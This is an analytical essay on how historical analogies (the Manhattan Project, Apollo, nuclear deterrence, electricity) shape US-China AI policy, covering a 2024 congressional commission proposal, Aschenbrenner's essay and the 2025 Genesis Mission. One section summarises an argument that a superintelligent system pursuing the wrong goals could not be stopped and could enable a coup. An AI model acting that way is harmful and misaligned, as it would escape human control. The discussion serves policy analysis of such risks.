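# Historical Analogies in the US-China AI Competition and the Policies They Support

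## What the comparisons are and how a comparison steers policy

The United States and China are competing to build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and people in both countries often explain that competition by comparing it to something in the past. Most of the comparisons come from the Second World War and the Cold War, including the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the nuclear arms race, the race to the Moon, deterrence, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The main exception is the spread of electricity. In an analogy, the past case is the source and the present case is the target. Officials, companies and analysts usually draw an analogy to argue for a programme, a budget request or an agreement.

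The Manhattan Project appeals to people who want a large, centrally directed state effort. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of that kind in 2024 to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, American investors and commentators compared the event to Sputnik and concluded that the United States should spend more and move faster. Journalists and politicians also describe the competition as an arms race. Some people infer from this that their own side must build quickly, and others that both sides should negotiate limits. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recalled the American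 victory in the space race and called for fewer rules and more construction.

Some security analysts compare the AI competition to nuclear deterrence. They propose that each power be able to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects and that the United States keep advanced chips away from rivals. Advocates of a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents point to the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. Economists and others who care most about the use of AI in ordinary firms and public services compare it to electricity and want governments to help it spread, which is also the aim of China's AI Plus programme.

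Most of these comparisons assume a race, but not everyone agrees that there is one. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why the two countries have chosen different AI strategies. If the US and China want different things from AI, it is hard to say what would count as winning.

### Terms, chips and who is ahead

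An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Writers on policy often include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary and a proposal can look quite different depending on which is used. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" for AI in general, so readers of American official texts have to check which sense applies.

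Chips matter because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes more. Only a few firms can design or manufacture the best chips. Because chips are physical goods, a government can stop a shipment of them more easily than it can stop an algorithm or a dataset from crossing a border. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review therefore treat chips much as nuclear policy treats uranium and plutonium, as the input to control.

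American companies made the three top-ranked AI models in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, came from Chinese companies and were some months behind.

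That is a statement about the best models, and a different measure could put a different country ahead. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey of metaphors for AI, Matthijs Maas writes that the definition of "AI" analysts adopt affects which metrics they collect, and so which nation they judge to be ahead. Someone who thinks of AI as a bomb will look at the most powerful system in each country, while someone who thinks of it as electricity will look at how many factories and hospitals use it.

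### How a past case becomes a policy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that leaders both reason from analogies and use them afterwards to sell decisions. Khong studied the American decision to intervene in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. Faced with a confusing situation, an official matches it to a familiar one and uses the old case to fill in what is unknown about the new one. This comparison helps the official define the problem, estimate the stakes and find a remedy. It also helps the official judge how likely the remedy is to work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong.

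The Korean War was the comparison that most influenced American policy on Vietnam in 1965. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea took the fighting in the south for an invasion by a communist neighbour. They thought inaction would invite further aggression, favoured sending American troops, and expected those troops to hold the line as they had in Korea. The comparison was also a warning, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces neared its border. Khong uses that memory to explain why Washington escalated by steps instead of striking the north with full force at once. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the escalation, compared the war to Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten the French in 1954, and expected failure.

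President Lyndon Johnson also had in mind Munich, the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote "To give in = another Munich" in a private note that Khong (2021) quotes in *Beware of Munich*. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, told Johnson repeatedly that Vietnam was not like Munich, but did not persuade him. Khong draws on social psychology to explain why officials so often use analogies badly. They tend to choose the case that comes to mind most easily, based on surface resemblance, and then interpret new evidence in light of that case.

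The expectation of success is probably the easiest part of an analogy to miss. People who propose a Manhattan Project don't argue that it will work, because the name already implies that it will. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 paper by the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, makes this point about calls for a crash programme in AI. Speakers who invoke the bomb project or the Apollo programme borrow the authority of a past success, and it is worth checking whether they have earned it.

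A serious objection is that this account gives analogies too much credit. Gavan Duffy criticised Khong's book while arguing for due weight to be given to "structure", the circumstances that constrain leaders whatever they believe. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, replied that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it tried to explain. The dispute also applies to AI, because a government that already wants to outspend a rival can find a precedent later. An analogy in a speech is therefore weak evidence that the analogy produced the policy. Khong could use private papers and interviews, but for decisions taken in 2025 and 2026, outsiders mostly have speeches, reports and official plans.

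Analogies may also sway the public less than speakers hope. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, drew comparisons to each audience's own past, such as the Holocaust for Germans and Israelis. People in every country responded with the expected emotions, but they became more willing to support aid to Ukraine only in Israel. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026) makes a stronger case that analogies persuade, though its results also show limits.

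Maas's survey covers effects of metaphors beyond those on leaders and voters. A metaphor can affect what engineers try to invent, which academic fields study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame them there, and how courts apply the law. Sometimes a metaphor becomes so familiar that people stop noticing it. For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to the survey, that description helped expand the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of a new command.

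An older case in the survey comes from the first Cold War rivalry over computing. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with. They worked on managing large systems and did little work on thinking machines, while the United States later spent $1 billion, between 1983 and 1993, on a programme to build them. The Soviet state still prized computers, and its early hardware development did not suffer.

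The survey groups 55 comparisons for AI by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Two of them account for much of the argument between Washington and Beijing. Policymakers who see AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons focus on geopolitics, development races between states and proliferation. Those who see it as an enabling technology like electricity focus on its use across sectors, its effect on industry and who gains or loses income. An official could hold both views, since neither is false, but a ministry that focuses first on proliferation will not easily come to budget for training hospital staff.

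A 2011 experiment that Maas cites suggests that comparisons have a modest effect on which policies people favour. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style measures, though a smaller majority still chose law and order.

### Four questions for testing an analogy

Maas proposes that people examine the metaphors they already use rather than search for the one correct metaphor. They would ask what each metaphor emphasizes, what it hides, what other metaphors would have fitted, and what regulation follows from it. Khong's account adds the questions of what remedy a comparison suggests and how much success it leads people to expect. Together, these questions form a short test for any proposal that relies on history.

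1. What exactly does the proposer take from the past case: a diagnosis, a sense of the stakes, a remedy, an expectation that the remedy will work?
2. Which features of the past case made the remedy possible, and does AI have them?
3. Did the remedy in fact work, by whose measure and at what cost?
4. Which other past case fits the same facts, and what would it lead people to do instead?

The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is a simple example. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and in 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a similar body to oversee superintelligence. The nuclear case gave them a diagnosis (a technology with great benefits and catastrophic risks), a remedy (international oversight) and, implicitly, the hope that such oversight can last.

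Most of the objections concern the features of the nuclear case that the remedy depends on. Software is easy to copy and hard to see, unlike nuclear material, which inspectors can find and weigh. Private companies build frontier models, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. The destruction of Hiroshima gave governments a common view of the nuclear danger, but they have no common view of the danger from AI. The agency has also had difficulty enforcing its own rules. Hatz's review finds all of these objections in the literature.

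Other precedents lead to proposals for different institutions. Civil aviation has an international organisation that sets safety standards. Climate policy has a scientific panel that assesses evidence, and particle physicists share a laboratory, CERN. Someone who starts with aviation will ask for common standards before inspectors.

This narrows the proposal but does not rule it out. In a 2023 study that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker argued that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. An agency that counts chips is much more modest than one that oversees superintelligence, and the case for it rests on a similarity that people can check.

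The fourth question is worth asking even when a comparison seems obvious. Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, summarise a journal issue on foreign-policy failures in which two scholars consider US-China relations in light of different periods of history. Khong examines the use of the Cold War analogy and warns of four mistakes in learning from history. Joseph Nye, who also thinks some historical analogies are misleading, recommends remembering how the powers sleepwalked into the First World War. A reader thinking of the Cold War worries about losing a long contest, while one thinking of 1914 worries about a war that nobody planned.

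### What scholars do with the nuclear analogy

Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one, and scholars have also studied it the most thoroughly. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The last area is the newest and most promising. Writers in it borrow risk thresholds, incident reporting and liability rules from the nuclear power industry, which has had decades to develop them.

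Scholars use the arms race analogy more carefully than its popular users do. They tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in most sectors, not a particular weapon, though they accept that an arms race could develop in military applications. Many list the same differences that complicate the inspection proposal, and add the speed of AI development as another.

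Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful despite those differences. It gives analysts terms such as deterrence and stability for describing where AI resembles the nuclear case and where it differs. It also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance; Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord (2022), looking at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, doubts that secrecy could give a leading AI project much time for safety work. And because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, people who propose something equally drastic for AI can point out that such a step has been considered before.

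Hatz's case is persuasive within limits, but the sample favours it. The search included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear domain and made recommendations, so it probably missed authors who had considered the comparison and dropped it. The case is also stronger for some uses than others. The comparison can still provide a warning or a vocabulary when the two technologies differ greatly, but Hatz says that copying a policy requires a much closer likeness. The commission was proposing to copy a policy when it asked Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

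## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, asked lawmakers to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security. All twelve members approved the report. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) explains that they also voted on which of their 32 recommendations mattered most. The AGI programme came first on the resulting list of ten.

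The commission asked for Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to the things AI developers need. DX is the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders, so a maker of chips or electrical transformers would have to fill the programme's orders before those of other customers.

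The commission wanted to copy the Manhattan Project's funding and its priority access to scarce supplies. It did not name a budget or a lead agency, ask for secrecy, or say how anyone would keep control of an AGI system once it existed.

The commission's definition of AGI contains two different standards. It first described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. Officials running such a programme could not tell from this definition when they had reached their goal.

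### The evidence about China

The commission set out its evidence in a chapter of the same report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and it quoted the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, who thought Chinese AI was at least two years behind. But it also pointed to China's heavy state spending, its official aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and an initiative to spread digital technology through Chinese industry.

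The military evidence was mostly about drones and surveillance. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI, most often for autonomous vehicles.

None of this shows a Chinese attempt to build AGI, although Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards it. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report on the day it came out and found that the term AGI appeared only where the commission recommended an American race. He also found technical errors, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". Lovely suggested a different precedent, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped justify a large build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

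The missing evidence matters more than the slips, which are minor. The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. They could also have defended the programme without citing a Chinese rival, by arguing that the first country to get AGI would gain a great deal no matter who else was trying. But then the United States would not be racing anyone and could choose its own pace. China's main AI programme since then, AI Plus, is about using AI across the economy.

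In February 2025, commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken discussed the recommendation in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The article described the commission as still wanting the project.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for AI for years before an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he says because he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document. In June he published the 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a fund to invest in AGI alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.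 He therefore had a financial stake in his forecast.

Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still compete to build it. He expected AGI by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected that this date rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

*The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to work for the Department of Defense roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright. Democratic allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt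 and Churchill secretly agreed to pool American and British work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner presents a government AGI project mainly as a prediction, but he also argues that it would be the only sane course. He draws an unusual lesson from the Manhattan Project, that governments start late. After Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 warning of a possible bomb, officials formed a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The committee then ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to neglect superintelligence in the same way and then mobilise all at once, as it did for Covid in March 2020. He would not repeat the secrecy that kept the Manhattan Project from Congress and even the vice president, and he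 suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

Aschenbrenner's proposal and the commission's share little beyond the name. Aschenbrenner wanted the state involved because he feared theft, reckless companies and private control of a decisive weapon. The commission wanted money and supplies so that the United States would build AGI first. Its two measures do not address most of Aschenbrenner's concerns.

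### What the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project was a US Army programme that began in the summer of 1942, after three years of smaller studies. It produced the first nuclear explosion in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Japan the following month. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

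About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in 1944, and it cost roughly $2 billion by the end of 1945. Only about 4 percent of that went to Los Alamos. More than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, the industrial sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) put peak spending at about 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in the 2020 US economy.

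Groves allowed workers to know only what their jobs required, and most of the people at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Money could speed up the Manhattan Project because the basic physics was already known. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still have had no bomb by 1935. Fission had not yet been discovered, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could divide the remaining work into separate problems, such as how to enrich uranium, how to work the metals and how to shape explosives that would compress plutonium evenly. Different teams could work on these at the same time, and Groves paid for several methods of enrichment at once because he didn't know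 which would work. Levin and Maas say that a problem that can be divided this way has a large "surface area". They use "runway" to mean the period when a massive engineering effort could finish the job within a few years.

### The German bomb and the Soviet one

Germany dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb near the start, though Americans often remember the Manhattan Project as a race against Hitler that their side won. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials elsewhere.

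Groves and the scientists could not have known this in 1942, so their fear was reasonable. By late 1944, however, an American intelligence team had found papers showing that Germany had no bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone else did. Evidently, a programme begun as insurance against a rival can continue after the rival has given up. An opinion article in Common Dreams blames wartime secrecy for suppressing the scientists' dissent, with some justification. Seventy scientists signed a petition in July 1945 to limit the bomb's use, and it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima.

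The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept information from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American colleague, each passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for such a test. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program a year or two, and Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without them. The American monopoly still lasted only four years, despite security far stricter than any AI company has tried.

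### How closely AI fits

The bomb was a single device with one use, and one test in the desert settled whether it worked, whereas no single test could settle whether a programme had achieved AGI as the commission defined it. People who think AI is ready for such a project can argue that the definition matters little, because companies already know how to improve models by adding computing power and data. That is a fair point, but it supports continuing to improve models, which companies will do anyway, and it doesn't give a state programme a defined end point.

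Private companies will pursue AGI even without a Manhattan Project because they have customers. Only governments wanted atomic bombs, whereas anyone might pay for a better AI model. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the companies that build the models also hold the intellectual property and attract the investment.

Public money could achieve less if private companies were already spending heavily on AGI. In 2020, Levin and Maas took the lack of multibillion-dollar budgets at AI laboratories as a sign that nobody saw a clear route to AGI. They expected a Manhattan-scale effort to be ten to a hundred times larger than any existing project, and beyond the means of private firms. Four years later, Aschenbrenner foresaw big technology companies each investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational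 Awareness"* (2024). Spending on that scale would suggest that a clear route to AGI is closer, but also that another $100 billion a year from the Treasury would make much less difference than federal money did in 1942. The government's powers, especially to prioritize some orders over others and to protect secrets, would then matter more than its money.

Aschenbrenner's plan to use contractors has a precedent in the Manhattan Project. The government owned the project's plants, but private firms built and operated many of them. DuPont ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. But DuPont had no bomb business to protect, while Google or OpenAI would bring models, staff and paying customers into a national project and would expect to keep them. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a complete one, so his plan would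 give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction.

Secrecy would also be harder. Physicists began to withhold their fission research in 1940, before most of the important results existed. AI researchers have already published many of their important results, and people all over the world know how to train a large model. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that most military technologies depend on a whole industrial base rather than one secret. It considers which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing, and rules out the software that makes models more useful, because a few engineers can write it in months. Chips are a better candidate, but a government can restrict them without running its own research programme.

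### The case for a state project

The best argument for state involvement is the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model. Fuchs could give Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief who took the weights of a superintelligent model would have the finished product. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. The company would need vetted staff, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, and only a government can provide some of these. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

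This is a good case for government-grade security, but not necessarily for a race. The intelligence agencies could help companies protect their model weights while the companies stayed independent, and this would be easier if the companies were not rushing. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent for security, since Klaus Fuchs passed his security checks and still gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

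A state could also pool computing power. Several companies now train similar models on separate clusters of chips, which a merged project could use together to train one model. Aschenbrenner hopes that a merged project with a comfortable lead could delay a training run if safety tests gave worrying results. Competing companies find it hard to delay because they may lose customers to their rivals. A single project would also find it hard if its managers thought China was close behind.

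Aschenbrenner objects to a chief executive having the final say over something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Gibbons partly shares this worry. She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and she lists the Manhattan Project framing among three aspects of the comparison that analysts have neglected. But she finds the analogy useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of AI companies likewise decide to release models that could harm millions, although the harm would come later and through other people's misuse.

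Gibbons's comparison poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's remedy. He treats the nuclear chain of command as proven, but she points out that it ends with one person. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, polls find most Americans uneasy with the present rule, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to authorise their use. A government takeover would replace several chief executives with one commander-in-chief. It would also add the checks of elections and courts, which is a real advantage, but Congress would have to write limits on the president's authority into the programme, and the commission did not propose any. Gibbons wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a programme dedicated to racing would reduce both.

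In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a national project with the present light regulation of companies. They favour neither, because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants countries to be able to halt dangerous AI development together. They judge the risk that humans lose control of AI to be high under both. They think a national project would carry less risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, because fewer people would have access to the most capable models, but more risk of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime.

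### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. This is demanding because progress would have to be too fast for rivals to catch up, and the system would have to defeat their nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments recognize this advantage and act rationally to survive. If Beijing did not see the importance of superintelligence, Washington would have no one to race against.

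Under those assumptions, China would expect an American project to end its ability to defend itself. It would have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finished, even at some risk of war. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not do so. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but its power use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. China could also steal the research, as the Soviet Union did. Better security would make theft harder, but it would also make China more likely to attack.

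If the project survived all that, its builders would still have to control what they had made. If a system able to overpower every army pursued the wrong goals, nobody could stop it. The rapid progress that could produce a decisive lead would also leave little time to develop and test methods of control. Manhattan Project physicists worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled this out before the first test. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation that would rule out a catastrophe from superintelligence.

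The last danger is that whoever controlled the system could stage a coup, because they would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race meant to protect liberal democracy would probably destroy it, even if the United States won.

They describe the choice facing the two governments as a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustration gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back. Then the average results are:

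- holding back: 10*p*
- racing: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even a rather poor inspection system would give both countries enough confidence to stop.

The answer depends heavily on the payoffs, though, and another example in the same paper is much less hopeful. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. It will then build, because that is the smaller risk. Inspections would change this decision only if they lowered its estimate of the Chinese risk to below 10 percent, so Washington would need to be more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman can reply that this example leaves out war and the threat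 to democracy, which would make building less attractive. Still, an inspection system that has to provide 90 percent confidence would be very different from one that has to provide 11 percent.

Levin and Maas had expected a prisoner's dilemma once governments saw a clear route to AGI. The disagreement is about whether a country would be better off as the only one with superintelligence than if nobody had it. Someone who thinks the system would probably be controllable and trusts the American government with it will say yes and will not feel trapped.

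The argument is open to other objections. Washington might start early because it expects Beijing to understand the stakes later, and hope to finish before then. Katzke and Futerman give this possibility too little attention, although a public programme described as a "Manhattan Project" would probably alert Beijing. Their hopes for verification also depend on superintelligence needing enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

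A person can also reject the idea of a decisive advantage and expect AI to strengthen a country gradually. Katzke and Futerman answer that gradual gains would spread across borders and give rivals time to respond, so no country would get far enough ahead to dominate. That seems right, and it removes both the trap and most of the reason for a crash programme. The commission roughly holds this gradual view, since it wrote about leadership and the balance of power and did not claim that AGI would defeat every other weapon. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner than to the commission, which has to explain why a gradual contest needs a Manhattan Project.

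### Apollo as the better model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a national programme but think the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, is a better precedent than the one the commission chose. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or around $100 billion in today's terms. But civilians ran Apollo in public and it produced guidance and propulsion technology with many uses, whereas the Army built the bomb in secret for a single purpose.

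Their main concern is that people will not use AI they do not trust. They offer nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with the bomb. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, so the example is weaker evidence than they suggest. Still, a secret military project would plausibly make the public more suspicious of AI.

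They also doubt that the United States would win a race decided by scale. AI development requires huge amounts of electricity and construction, and China is good at supplying both. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, but it can partly compensate by using older chips in larger numbers.

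Chessen and Martell's programme would devote much of its effort to getting people to use AI. It would teach the public about the technology and set up advice services for small businesses, modelled on the agricultural extension offices that bring new methods to farmers. It would support applications in health care, education and cyber defence. It would also fund research that companies neglect, safety and security work, a national data infrastructure and new power plants. Diplomats would try to keep the competition with China from escalating.

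Apollo is an odd model for this list. It had a goal as definite as building the bomb, a deadline that President Kennedy set in 1961, and a single customer, NASA. It was also a race against the Soviet Union. Helping small businesses use AI has no equivalent of a Moon landing. Chessen and Martell can fairly take civilian control and openness from Apollo, and a government could copy those. Their strongest claim is that the country that applies AI most widely will gain the most, but the spread of electricity is a closer precedent for that than either programme. The White House nonetheless compared the Genesis Mission, its national programme for AI in science, to the Manhattan Project when it launched the effort in November 2025.

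## The Genesis Mission of 2025

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It does not mention AGI, which the commission had wanted a Manhattan Project to build.

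Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already been using the comparison for nine months. He made his "Manhattan Project 2" remark on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratory reported that he compared the urgency of its wartime beginnings with that of the AI race. *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, a report by the Nashville public radio station WPLN, quotes him as saying it was critical "that the United States wins this race". He was announcing that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI.

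On the same visit, Wright stopped by an event where scientists from nine national laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. That was much closer to what Genesis became. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported that later in 2025 he wrote on X, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". Within about a year, American officials and advisers had used the Manhattan Project's name for a programme to build AGI, a push for nuclear power, the AI race as a whole and a science programme.

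### What Trump ordered

Trump told the Department of Energy to build an American Science and Security Platform. The department runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The platform is supposed to connect the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades, and AI models trained on those data. Researchers would use it to test hypotheses, and in some laboratories AI would direct robots that carry out experiments.

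The order set short deadlines. Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, 90 days to identify the computers he could use, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. Most of these tasks are lists, plans and reviews, which a department can finish quickly without new money.

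The order provided no new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. Trump made the demonstration "subject to available appropriations" and repeated the condition for most of the other costly steps. He also did not give Genesis the multiyear contracts or the top priority for supplies that the commission had wanted to copy from the 1940s. Companies would take part through partnership agreements, and the department would write rules on who owns the resulting inventions and who may use the platform.

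### The first year

The department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, largely for the platform, and offered another $293 million in March 2026 to teams working on the challenges. Small awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000 and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Teams submitted more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, called this a departmental record by a wide margin. In June, the department and Japan agreed on a $1 billion partnership to share information.

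Other agencies joined in July. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, datasets and the use of research facilities. On the same day, the department named its first 278 projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Selection did not yet guarantee funding, since the department could still cancel any project during negotiations.

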